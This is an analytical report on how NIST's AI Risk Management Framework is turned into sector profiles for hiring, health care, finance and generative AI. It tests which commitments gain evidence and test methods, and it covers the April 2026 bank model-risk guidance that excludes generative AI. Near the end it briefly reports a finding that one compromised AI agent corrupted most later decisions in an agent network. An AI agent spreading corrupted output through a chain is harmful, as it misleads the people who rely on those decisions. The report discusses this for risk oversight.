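# From general AI risk frameworks to sector profiles: which commitments become testable, which drop out, and what this means for frontier safety frameworks

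## General AI risk frameworks and how a profile is made

An AI risk management framework sets out how an organisation can find, measure and reduce the harm its AI systems might do. Standards agencies, governments and trade groups publish these frameworks. General frameworks are written for hospitals, banks and software start-ups alike, so they consist mostly of commitments, which are outcomes an organisation should achieve, stated without a test. "Harmful bias is managed" is a typical commitment. A profile is a version of a general framework adapted to one sector, use or technology. Profiles or comparable sector rules exist for hiring, health care, finance and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

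An employer, a rejected applicant or a government inspector who reads that sentence about bias cannot tell from it whether the company has done enough. A profile for hiring could settle this by specifying a measurement and a threshold. It could also repeat the sentence with the word "hiring" added, or drop it. What happens to each commitment matters beyond the four sectors because the companies that build the most capable AI models now publish their own policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, which also contain broad promises.

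### The AI RMF

The general framework behind much of this is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, released it in January 2023 under a 2020 act of Congress. The framework defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the severity of its consequences, and is intended for organisations of any size in any sector.

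NIST wrote the AI RMF partly to address the vagueness of earlier frameworks. In a workshop presentation, *The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, the agency observed that many frameworks of principles had appeared but "remained too high-level for implementers". It offered the AI RMF as a way to turn such principles into "concrete targets and actions". People who have to apply the AI RMF now make much the same complaint about it.

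The framework has two main parts. One is a list of seven characteristics that a trustworthy AI system has:

- valid and reliable: it does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing so
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully
- accountable and transparent: the people who deal with it can get information about it and its outputs
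- explainable and interpretable: they can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats the first of these as the base for the rest, since a system that does not work is not trustworthy, however private or secure it may be. The characteristics can also conflict. Where data are sparse, for instance, techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy, which can affect decisions about fairness. NIST notes that analysis can show that such a tradeoff exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it.

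The other part, the Core, lists the outcomes organisations should achieve. Its four functions are divided into 19 categories, which are divided into 72 subcategories. For example, Govern 1.1 is the first subcategory of the first category under Govern.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and a culture of risk management that run through the other functions | 6 | 19 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3) |
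| Map | Works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 | The organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances (Map 1.5) |
| Measure | Tests and tracks the risks it has mapped | 4 | 22 | The organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results (Measure 2.11) |
| Manage | Decides what to do about those risks | 4 | 13 | The organisation determines whether development or deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1) |

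Most of the commitments are in the subcategories, which read as descriptions of a finished state. Many end in the word "documented", and an organisation could satisfy many of the subcategories by writing things down. It also does not have to adopt all 72. NIST states that the actions in the Core are not a checklist, and users may choose the categories and subcategories that suit their resources.

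### What the AI RMF leaves open

The AI RMF is voluntary, and using it does not commit an organisation to any particular level of safety. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which is NIST's term for how much risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives. Its closest equivalent to a limit is Measure 2.6, under which the risk that remains in a system must not exceed the tolerance. But the organisation sets that tolerance itself, under Map 1.5. Two lenders could run the same system with the same error rate, and one would meet Measure 2.6 while the other failed it because they had set different tolerances.

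NIST left the choice of metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgment, and aimed for a catalogue of outcomes rather than uniform requirements. It did so partly because acceptable risk depends heavily on the setting. A rate of false alarms that is annoying in a spam filter could be disastrous in a cancer test, so one limit would not suit both. There was also no consensus on sound ways to measure many of the risks, and NIST warned that organisations can oversimplify or game the measurements they have.

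These are decent reasons, but the framework alone cannot settle a dispute about whether an organisation has managed a risk well enough. In 2023 NIST also offered no evidence that adopting the framework makes systems more trustworthy, and left that evaluation for future work. It referred organisations to the existing rules of their sector or profession for risk criteria and tolerances, and told them to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no such rules exist. The numbers missing from the framework should therefore be found at the sector level, if they exist at all.

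NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but had published no replacement by early December 2026. NIST notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A September 2026 executive order, described by Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, directs federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) still lists the framework under its old title.

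Two international standards overlap with the AI RMF. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and processes for AI. It has 38 controls under nine objectives, and accredited bodies can certify an organisation against it, which is not possible with the AI RMF (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to AI.

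### Three kinds of profile

NIST expected profiles from the start and described three kinds, which its *AI RMF Profiles* reproduces. One kind, the use-case profile, applies the framework's functions, categories and subcategories to a specific setting. NIST's own examples were a hiring profile and a fair housing profile, so the idea of rewriting the framework for employers was there from the beginning. Another kind, the cross-sectoral profile, covers a technology or business process that many sectors share, such as large language models, cloud services or procurement. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST published in July 2024, is a cross-sectoral profile.

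A temporal profile, by contrast, describes the state of risk management at one moment, either as it is now (a current profile) or as the organisation or sector wants it to be (a target profile). Comparing the two shows the gaps, which an action plan can then address. An organisation can draw up both for itself, and neither has to be binding. Someone who claims to have "a profile" may therefore mean either a set of expectations for a whole sector or a description of their own current practice.

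By NIST's definition, a use-case profile reflects the requirements, risk tolerance and resources of the framework's user. Two hospital groups could therefore write valid profiles with different demands for the same diagnostic tool. NIST also prescribed no template, to allow flexibility. The AI RMF thus does not require a profile's writer to add a test, or even to explain why subcategories were left out.

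The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed its own template, the *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*. CSET wanted profiles to define who manages which risk, what actions go with each role, and when in a system's life the role matters. It drew on existing cybersecurity profiles and a US Department of Defense guide to planning tests. The writer of a profile must say who can sign off a task and who can accept a risk. The writer then lays out the stages of the system's life and the decision points in each stage. Every decision point must have entrance and exit criteria and a list of the documents it should produce.

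The template also ranks subcategories by stakeholder and by stage. CSET's worked example is for a system operator, the person or team that runs the system day to day. Monitoring the system in production (Measure 2.4) gets high priority, at the deployment and monitoring stages. Measuring performance under conditions similar to real use (Measure 2.3) gets medium priority, during evaluation and deployment. The subcategory on evaluations that involve human subjects (Measure 2.2) gets low priority, during design and evaluation. These rankings are CSET's illustration and do not come from NIST.

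The template improves on a bare list of 72 outcomes, particularly on who decides what. The exit criteria are the conditions a system must meet before it moves on, so they are the natural place for a pass mark. But the template's usefulness depends on what people write in it, and someone could enter a criterion as vague as "The system performs acceptably." Ranking also has a drawback, because CSET allows a simple division into relevant and not relevant. A subcategory marked not relevant drops out of the profile, perhaps without anyone having argued that it should.

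### Five questions to put to a commitment

The five questions below are a consistent way to describe what a commitment gains when it moves from the general text into a sector. They are this report's own and do not come from NIST, CSET or the ISO standards.

1. Is there a responsible party, a particular role or organisation that has to act?
2. Is there required evidence, which that party must produce?
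3. Is there a defined test method, so that two people who check the same system would do roughly the same thing?
4. Is there a pass mark, a result that separates enough from not enough?
5. Is there an outside checker who can impose a consequence?

NIST makes it the "joint responsibility of all AI actors" to judge whether AI suits a given purpose. Those actors include the developer, which builds the system or model, and the deployer, which puts it to use. The two may measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its method. If a profile leaves responsibility joint, each can reasonably assume that the other has done the test.

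A rule can have a pass mark without having everything above it on the list. Measure 2.11 requires an evaluation of fairness and a record of the results but sets no pass mark, so a system meets it however poor the results are, as long as they are recorded. Measure 2.6 does contain a limit of sorts, the organisation's risk tolerance, but specifies no method for finding out whether a system is within it. ISO/IEC 42001 brings in an outside auditor who can refuse a certificate, but, as Dhiman points out, the standard governs the organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. A score out of five would hide these differences, because two rules could each score two without sharing any feature on the list.

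This report counts a commitment as surviving in a profile if it gains at least required evidence and a defined test method. If the profile omits the commitment or only restates it, it has dropped out. A limit is not required, because once an organisation has measured something in a known way and kept the record, a regulator, a court or a customer can apply their own limit. A limit with no method is much harder for anyone to use. Still, a measurement with no limit will sometimes change nothing. A commitment that survives can also be a bad rule. The profile may specify a measurement that misses most of the harm, and NIST's warning about gaming applies with more force once a number decides the outcome.

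### From Govern 1.1 to GV-1.1.1

Govern 1.1, the first subcategory in the AI RMF, shows how the questions work. It reads: "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." It does not specify who should do any of this.

The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit body made up of financial firms and industry groups, published the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) in February 2026. It expands the AI RMF into 230 control objectives. Each is a specific result that a policy, process or technical measure must achieve, and against which someone can collect evidence. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that contributed to the framework, reproduces objective GV-1.1.1 in *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). Under this objective, which falls directly under Govern 1.1, an organisation identifies and monitors the laws,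 regulations, contractual obligations and sector requirements that apply to it, and integrates them into its policies, procedures and operations for AI. It also updates its governance documents, brings its working practices into line, and keeps verifying compliance "as requirements evolve".

This wording is clearer than the original because it spells out "managed" as a set of activities and covers contracts as well as laws. The improvement on the five questions is modest, though. The responsible party is still "the organization", with no role specified. The improvement on evidence is harder to judge. A companion guide gives five illustrative controls and four examples of effective evidence for every objective, and Vixio's *Regulatory Influencer* mentions tools such as a formal programme for monitoring regulation and a central compliance registry. A bank that keeps such a registry could show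 it to an auditor. But KPMG describes the examples as directional guidance, with no guarantee that they will meet regulatory or auditing expectations, so the evidence is suggested, not required.

The objective mentions verification but doesn't specify a method, a frequency, a sample of systems, or a pass mark. To give an invented example, a pass mark could require the registry to list, within 30 days of a new rule taking effect, every AI system the rule covers and the person answerable for each. An auditor could quickly check that and find that the bank had failed, but GV-1.1.1 provides no basis for such a finding. As for outside checking, the law firm ZwillGen describes the framework's materials as non-binding, so missing the objective carries no penalty of its own. GV-1.1.1 adds to Govern 1.1, but the commitment has not survived by the standard above.

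Translating Govern 1.1 into the international standard adds little here, because the corresponding headings also name activities. NIST maps Govern 1.1 to the ISO/IEC 42001 clauses on understanding the organisation's context and planning its AI objectives, and to guidance on writing and reviewing an AI policy.

GV-1.1.1 is a commitment to obey the law, and it can hardly state what every law requires. Any threshold for meeting it is in the laws themselves, which differ. In the Playbook, its online companion to the AI RMF, NIST notes under this subcategory that legal requirements vary with the application. It gives the example of tests for disparate impact, where a policy that looks neutral burdens one group more than others. The law does not apply these tests uniformly. To find out what would count as compliance, a bank, hospital or employer has to consult the statute or regulator's guidance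 behind the control objective.

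## The profiles for hiring, health care, finance and generative AI

NIST itself wrote only one of the four documents, the Generative AI Profile of July 2024. Its AI RMF page also lists a planned profile for critical infrastructure, but none for hiring, health care or finance. A federally funded partnership wrote the hiring framework, and financial firms and regulators together produced the one for finance. In health care, a hospital accreditor and an industry coalition issued guidance that serves roughly the same purpose as a profile. None of these documents is legally binding.

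### Hiring

The Partnership on Employment & Accessible Technology (PEAT) published its AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework, which is based on the AI RMF, in September 2024. The US Labor Department's Office of Disability Employment Policy funded it, according to Enterprise AI World's *U.S. Department of Labor Introduces Framework to Help Employers Maintain Inclusive Hiring*. The framework is more for employers who deploy hiring tools than for the companies that build them, and it focuses mainly on disability. For example, a tool that scores recorded interviews might mark down an applicant whose disability affects their speech or eye contact.

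PEAT replaced the four functions of the AI RMF with ten focus areas, which Venable's *Ten Focus Areas for Avoiding AI Hiring Discrimination* (2024) summarises for employers. In short form they are:

1. Identify the legal requirements.
2. Establish staff roles and training.
3. Make an inventory of the technology.
4. Work with responsible vendors.
5. Assess possible benefits and harms.
6. Provide accommodations.
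7. Use explainable AI and give notices.
8. Ensure effective human oversight.
9. Manage incidents and appeals.
10. Monitor the tools regularly.

Most of these have a counterpart in the AI RMF, but none of its 72 subcategories mentions accommodations. They come from US disability law, which requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for applicants. Here PEAT did what a use-case profile is supposed to do by adding a duty that matters in one sector and that a general text would miss.

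PEAT gives practices, goals and sample activities for each focus area, but does not expect employers to do everything. Proskauer, a law firm, notes that the framework lacks the force of law and that PEAT encourages employers to "pace" themselves and begin with whichever area makes most sense for them. Webinar slides from the National Industry Liaison Group (NILG, 2024) describe a starting page for each role, from which employers can skip around. This flexibility helps a small company with one recruiter, but it also makes the claim "we follow the PEAT framework" impossible to disprove, since a company that had only listed its tools could make it in good faith.

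The framework connects to binding law through its first focus area, in which employers identify the laws that apply to them. Venable points out that these can depend on where the business is. For example, an employer in New York City must account for the city's law on bias audits of hiring tools, and PEAT's text does not change what that law requires.

PEAT and the Labor Department held listening sessions with more than 50 people, including disability advocates, employers, developers and hiring platforms, and ran an online dialogue with the public, according to the NILG slides. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, pointed out that no employers attended the April 2023 event where the work began, and that employers had no chance to comment directly on the draft, though they are its main audience. Littler's clients have an interest in lighter rules, but the complaint has some substance,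 because the people who run hiring are most likely to notice that a sample activity cannot be done in a real recruitment cycle.

It is unclear whether PEAT still maintains the framework. That matters most for the focus area on legal requirements, which goes out of date whenever a state or city passes a new hiring law.

### Health care

No official AI RMF profile for health care appears on NIST's list. The nearest equivalent is the guidance on responsible use of AI that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued in September 2025. The Joint Commission is a private non-profit organisation that accredits most US hospitals. CHAI is a coalition whose members include hospital systems and technology companies. Their guidance is for the organisations that use AI in care, so it is mostly about deployers, and it has seven elements:

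- policies and governance structures for AI
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security and protections on the use of data
- ongoing monitoring of quality
- voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

Readers of the AI RMF would recognise much of this. But the two organisations did not arrange their guidance by the framework's functions and subcategories, so a hospital cannot look up Measure 2.11, for example, to see whether and how the guidance covers it. The guidance is a separate text on the same subject and not really a profile by NIST's definition.

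The element on blinded reporting is the most distinctive. Under the AI RMF, organisations should communicate incidents and errors to those concerned (Manage 4.3), but NIST does not specify a channel. Hospitals already have channels for reporting medical errors confidentially so that others can learn from them, and the guidance extends this practice to AI. But the reporting is voluntary, so a hospital can leave a failed diagnostic tool unreported without departing from the guidance.

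When the guidance came out, hospitals did not have to follow it to be accredited. The Joint Commission and CHAI said that more detailed, practical playbooks would come next, followed by a voluntary certification based on them. The certification matters most for the five questions, because a certifier has to decide which records to accept and which hospitals to turn down. Without one, a hospital can interpret "ongoing monitoring of quality" however it likes. Making the guidance a condition of accreditation would put even more pressure on hospitals, because accreditation is one of the ways a US hospital can qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Binding rules on health AI come from other sources, such as federal requirements on what developers of health software must disclose.

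### Finance

The FS AI RMF is by far the longest of the four documents. The US Treasury released it on 19 February 2026 together with a lexicon of AI terms. The Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* credits the work to a committee of financial regulators and to the AI group of the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body. More than 100 financial organisations took part, and the Cyber Risk Institute hosts the files. Unlike in PEAT's drafting, the firms that the framework would affect helped to write it.

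The framework has four components. An organisation first fills in a questionnaire, which places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. It then turns to the Risk and Control Matrix, a table of the 230 control objectives. For each objective, the matrix gives the stages at which it applies, the risk it addresses, the trustworthiness characteristic it serves, the AI RMF subcategory it belongs to and advice on implementation. A guidebook explains how to use the questionnaire and the matrix, and a reference guide supplies the sample controls and evidence.

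The questionnaire covers six topics: business impact, governance, deployment model, use of third-party AI, organisational goals, and the sensitivity of data. According to FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* (2026), the organisation starts with the statements for the most advanced stage and moves down, stopping at the first stage where any of the six statements fits. One advanced use of AI is therefore enough to put a whole bank in a high stage. Each stage includes the objectives of the stages below it. The descriptions in this table condense KPMG's, and the counts are FTI Consulting's.

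| Stage | How the organisation uses AI | Control objectives | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Not in critical functions or business decisions | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | For non-critical tasks, with no external-facing use and no sensitive data | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | To drive some outcomes, but not critical business decisions | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | For autonomous decisions in critical functions, with sensitive data or internal models | 230 | 37 |

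The number of objectives increases most between the two lowest stages. A credit union that moves from Initial to Minimal takes on 105 more objectives, nearly three times as many as a bank that moves from Evolving to Embedded. Because institutions determine their own stage with a questionnaire, this gives small ones a reason to rate themselves Initial. FTI Consulting calls the questionnaire subjective and notes that people in the same organisation may answer it differently.

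FTI Consulting illustrates the problem with a hypothetical mid-sized bank that has a customer chatbot and has given all its employees access to ChatGPT. It treats the choice between the Minimal and Evolving stages as a judgment call and leans towards Evolving, since one employee who uses ChatGPT with customer data may expose the bank to more risk than its controls allow for. KPMG's description of the stages seems to rule out Minimal more directly, because AI at that stage is not external-facing and a customer chatbot is. Two careful people could place this bank at different stages, which would change the number of objectives that apply to it by 67.

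Before it can answer the questionnaire, a bank also has to know where it uses AI, including in vendor products and in tools that employees have adopted without asking. Building that inventory is itself one of the framework's requirements, with six control objectives under GV-1.6. FTI Consulting sensibly advises banks to make a rough inventory first and improve it later, but a bank that misses a system at this point may place itself in too low a stage and never reach the objectives that would have helped to find it.

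Once the hypothetical bank has chosen its stage, the matrix gives it specific objectives. For the chatbot, FTI Consulting picks out objectives on evaluating suppliers (GV-6.1.1), service agreements with them (GV-6.2.3), monitoring performance in production (MS-2.4.1) and responding to incidents (MG-4.1.6). The bank probably does some of this already for other software. For staff use of ChatGPT, the objectives are different and include an acceptable use policy (GV-1.2.3), rules on how long to keep data (GV-1.1.6) and policies on human supervision (GV-3.2.1). A manager who had only the AI RMF would have to work out most of these from its broad outcomes.

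The Cyber Risk Institute and KPMG, both close to the framework, describe its evidence differently. The Institute's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), presents the control objectives as a fourth tier below NIST's functions, categories and subcategories, with "clear evidentiary expectations". KPMG treats the reference guide's samples, which total 1,150 controls and 920 pieces of evidence, as guidance, and this fits the text better. It also advises firms to weigh the value of any evidence against the cost of producing it.

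Opinions also differ on how long the framework will remain optional in practice. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) predicts that examiners will base their questions on it and ask who owns each control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) more cautiously predicts that the framework will become a reference point in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations. Both firms advise clients on such matters, so they have some interest in the framework seeming important.

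Contracts are the most straightforward of these routes. If a bank writes a control objective into its agreement with a chatbot supplier, the supplier takes on a legal duty that the framework alone did not create. Examinations are a less certain route because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has since given its examiners their own framework. OCC (2026) has sixteen components and applies mainly to generative and agentic AI (systems that take actions with limited human direction), while the existing guidance on model risk covers other models. An examiner who wants a structure for questioning a bank about its chatbot therefore does not need the FS AI RMF.

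### Generative AI and critical infrastructure

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed NIST to write the Generative AI Profile as a companion to the AI RMF. NIST drew on a public working group of more than 2,500 people. Both developers and deployers can use the profile.

The generative AI profile starts from twelve risks that the technology creates or makes worse. Five concern what a model produces: confabulation (false statements presented with confidence), dangerous, violent or hateful content, obscene or abusive content, damage to the integrity of public information, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other seven are data privacy, information security, intellectual property, harmful bias or homogenisation, people misjudging or over-relying on a system, environmental impacts, and risks from other suppliers' components.

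NIST then lists suggested actions by AI RMF subcategory. Each action has an identifier and a list of the risks it addresses, and each group of actions comes with the kinds of people who might carry them out. The first action, GV-1.1-001, falls under the same subcategory as the financial sector's GV-1.1.1. It is to align the development and use of generative AI with applicable laws, including those on data privacy, copyright and intellectual property. Unlike the financial version, NIST's names the areas of law most likely to affect generative AI, but NIST does not state what record would prove the work had been done.

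The profile shrank from more than 400 actions in the public draft of April 2024 to just over 200 in the final text of July 2024. The list of risks stayed about the same length, but NIST rearranged it. The draft grouped toxicity with bias and homogenisation, while the final text groups hateful content with dangerous and violent content. Some of the missing actions may have been duplicates, since a long draft tends to repeat advice under different subcategories. Others may have contained a specific test that nothing replaced. Only a line-by-line comparison for each commitment can show which actions were duplicates and which were lost tests.

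Three of the twelve risks (information integrity, bias and environmental impacts) are close to the subjects that the White House's AI Action Plan directs NIST to remove from the AI RMF. The directive applies to the framework itself, and it is unclear whether NIST will revise the profile to match.

NIST's next profile is for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan in April. The profile would help operators choose practices for managing risk and then communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. NIST intends it for all critical infrastructure sectors, which in the United States include health care and financial services, so hospitals and banks may eventually have a second NIST profile to consider.

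The concept note is only two pages long, but it is more concrete about engineering than the other documents are about their own subjects. Sheh and Stanley list needs such as deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. Their examples include robots with fail-safe controllers and systems for predicting grid stability with "verifiable performance guarantees". An engineer can design a test for such properties, for example by cutting the power to a sensor and checking whether the controller shuts down safely. The note contains no thresholds yet, and NIST is still asking operators for use cases and for gaps they see in current guidance.

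### How the documents rework the AI RMF

PEAT and the two health organisations shortened the general text, while NIST and the financial sector lengthened it. People are more likely to finish a short document, but shortening can hide what was removed. PEAT reduced 72 subcategories to ten focus areas without having to say which it had merged and which it had dropped. An employer who uses only the PEAT framework will not know that the dropped subcategories existed.

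NIST also left some subcategories out of the Generative AI Profile, but the effect is different because the profile supplements the AI RMF. A developer who uses the profile should still have the AI RMF at hand, and a missing subcategory may only mean that NIST had nothing specific to generative AI to add. Whether an omission matters depends on whether people use a profile without the framework.

The longer documents divide each outcome into smaller parts, some much easier to check than others. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) paraphrases examples from the FS AI RMF. GV-1.2.3 calls for the organisation to develop an acceptable use policy for AI. An outsider could quickly establish whether the policy exists, though not whether it is any good. Map 5.2.2 is at the other extreme. It calls for the organisation to engage with stakeholders to gather insights and develop action plans that detect, prevent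 and mitigate risks, and the minutes of almost any meeting could be offered as evidence. GV-1.1.3 falls in between. It calls for procedures to validate that AI systems comply with the law, including audits and impact assessments, but the paraphrase doesn't specify how often to carry these out or on which systems.

Only the finance profile sets objectives by stage of adoption. The AI RMF lets each organisation pick the subcategories that suit its resources, and PEAT similarly lets it choose focus areas. In finance, two banks that place themselves in the same stage have the same list of objectives. This removes much of the discretion and gives a supervisor or customer something to compare. All the remaining discretion is in the questionnaire. A commitment can also be detailed at the Embedded stage but absent at the Initial stage, where 209 of the 230 objectives do not apply, so it is always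 worth checking at which stage an objective begins.

The documents differ widely in the evidence they describe. An employer could carry out many of PEAT's sample activities without leaving any record. The financial reference guide describes the records themselves, which is a real advance even if they are only examples. For generative AI, other organisations have tried to supply what the profile lacks. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026), for instance, links the profile to a separate catalogue of controls. A company that wants something to audit can use such a mapping, but the controls come from the catalogue, not from NIST.

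PEAT wrote accommodation, a duty from disability law, directly into its list, while the financial framework mostly refers to law in general terms. KPMG lists the European Union's AI Act and the US guidance on bank models among its sources, yet an objective such as GV-1.1.1 refers only to "applicable" laws. PEAT's approach is more useful to someone without a lawyer, but it goes out of date faster, and a bank that operates in many countries could hardly use a document that spelled out the law of each.

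### What the counts can and cannot show

Counts like 72, 230 and 400 depend largely on how a document's writers divided the text, so they don't reliably measure how demanding it is. In Illinois Lawyer Now's paraphrase, the financial objective Measure 2.10.1 covers an initial examination of privacy risks, a record of the results, and mechanisms for handling incidents such as data breaches. Splitting it into three objectives would have raised the framework's total from 230 to 232 without adding any requirements.

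The counts better show where the writers put their effort. This table compares the 230 control objectives with the 72 subcategories they expand.

| Function | AI RMF subcategories | Share of total | FS AI RMF control objectives | Share of total | Objectives per subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 26% | 81 | 35% | 4.3 |
| Map | 18 | 25% | 47 | 20% | 2.6 |
| Measure | 22 | 31% | 59 | 26% | 2.7 |
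| Manage | 13 | 18% | 43 | 19% | 3.3 |
| All | 72 | 100% | 230 | 100% | 3.2 |

Measure is the largest function in the AI RMF, but in the financial version Govern is much larger. The financial version expands the parts on policies, roles and suppliers most, and the parts on identifying and testing risks least. This may be because banks have long had separate guidance on how to test models, so there was less need to add detail there. Even so, new tests make up a smaller share of the profile than some readers might expect. The 59 Measure objectives are not necessarily weak, because a single objective with a good method could be worth more than ten about policy.

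Counts also measure workload reasonably well. A bank that moves from 126 objectives to 193 has more to do, whatever the quality of the additions, and can plan staff and budget accordingly. Counts work badly as a score, though. A bank in the Evolving stage that reports meeting 180 of its 193 objectives would score 93%, but the 13 it misses could be minor gaps in documentation or could include monitoring the one model that decides who gets a loan.

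## Which systems the requirements cover

A bank could meet every control objective and still run an untested AI system, because the rules on testing may not cover that system. The AI RMF covers almost any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. Sector rules are usually narrower. Definitions, size thresholds and exemptions, sometimes in a footnote, limit which systems they cover, and their requirements for evidence, test methods and pass marks do not apply to systems outside those limits.

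### The bank regulators' model guidance of April 2026

US banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to price risk and to detect fraud. In 2011 their supervisors issued SR 11-7, which described how to check such models and called for validation by people independent of the builders. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced it. The Federal Reserve calls the new text SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

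The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) narrows the definition of a model to complex quantitative methods that produce numerical estimates from data and rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex" and also covered methods based on mathematical theories. The new definition expressly excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

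Under this definition, a lender that estimates each applicant's chance of default from ten years of repayment records is using a model. A lender that automatically rejects everyone who earns less than $30,000, a figure a manager picked without any analysis, is not using one, although it may turn away just as many people and has less evidence for doing so. The definition is narrow because a bank that had to validate every spreadsheet would have little time left for the models that matter. But it classifies systems by how they work, which only partly determines how much harm they can do.

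The agencies also limit the guidance by size, expecting it to be "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may still cover a smaller bank if the bank's models are common and complex enough to create significant risk, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, states that the guidance applies to all community banks, subject to these limitations. A $5 billion bank that lends across the country through an app could therefore argue that the guidance covers it or that it does not.

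Smaller banks do have other examiners. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." This is the most important exclusion for AI, but the guidance still covers other AI models, such as a credit score that a bank builds with machine learning. The agencies expect a bank's own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for anything outside the guidance.

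This exclusion is awkward to apply to a mixed system. Suppose a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes the income figures to a conventional credit model. The guidance covers the credit model but not the language model, yet a misread payslip changes the score. Because the guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, a careful validator could still investigate misread payslips, but a less careful one could cite the footnote as a reason not to check the language model's output.

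Even for the models the guidance covers, the agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In another footnote, they leave open the possibility of action over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit model would therefore need one of those grounds to act.

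By excluding generative AI, the agencies therefore took away an agreed description of how to check a system, but not a binding rule, since covered models do not have one here either. For covered models, the guidance describes assessing the design, comparing outputs with real results, and monitoring over time. It describes nothing equivalent for a chatbot that advises borrowers. The agencies provided no replacement, so commitments on generative AI lack a defined test method, which is half of what a commitment needs to survive.

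### The regulators' reason and the reaction

The agencies explained the exclusion in the same few words, saying that the technology is new and changes fast. In its news release, the OCC (2026) also presented the revision as part of a wider effort to reduce unnecessary burden. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, took the exclusion as a sign that regulators find definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing this fast, and argued that banks still have to deal with the risks.

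The reason is partly convincing. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with the defaults that follow, but no single later event shows whether a chatbot's paragraph was right. A supplier may also change the model between checks. Still, rapid change justifies short, frequently updated guidance as much as it justifies no guidance, and the OCC chose something like the short, updated kind for its own examiners less than seven months later.

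In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) urged the government to explain how the existing guidance on models and suppliers applied to AI. The revised guidance excluded generative AI, and the industry seemed content with that. Rob Nichols, the president of the American Bankers Association, said that examiners often assessed banks' AI under the old framework, which predated generative AI, and that this had created uncertainty and held back innovation. In his statement, quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), he said the exclusion helps community banks in particular. This is a little odd, because most community banks have well under $30 billion in assets and the guidance was already unlikely to concern them.

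The main objection is that nothing replaced the 2011 approach. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, makes this objection while accepting that the approach suited language models badly and that the OCC was right to stop applying it. Examiners can still ask, on grounds of safety and soundness, how a bank tests and monitors its AI agents and who challenges the results. Banks would then face much the same questions as before, with less idea of how to answer them well.

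The piece also argues that agents need more than the old guidance offered. Under SR 11-7, a model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. Agents often work in networks, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can spread far before anyone notices. As evidence, the piece cites a Galileo AI finding that a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. The mechanism is plausible, but the piece does not describe the set-up, so the figure is a weak guide to what would happen in a real bank. The April guidance does address this kind of problem, describing sound practice as assessing risk both for individual models and across models, including how they depend on each other. Because of the footnote, that advice covers chains of conventional models but not chains of agents.

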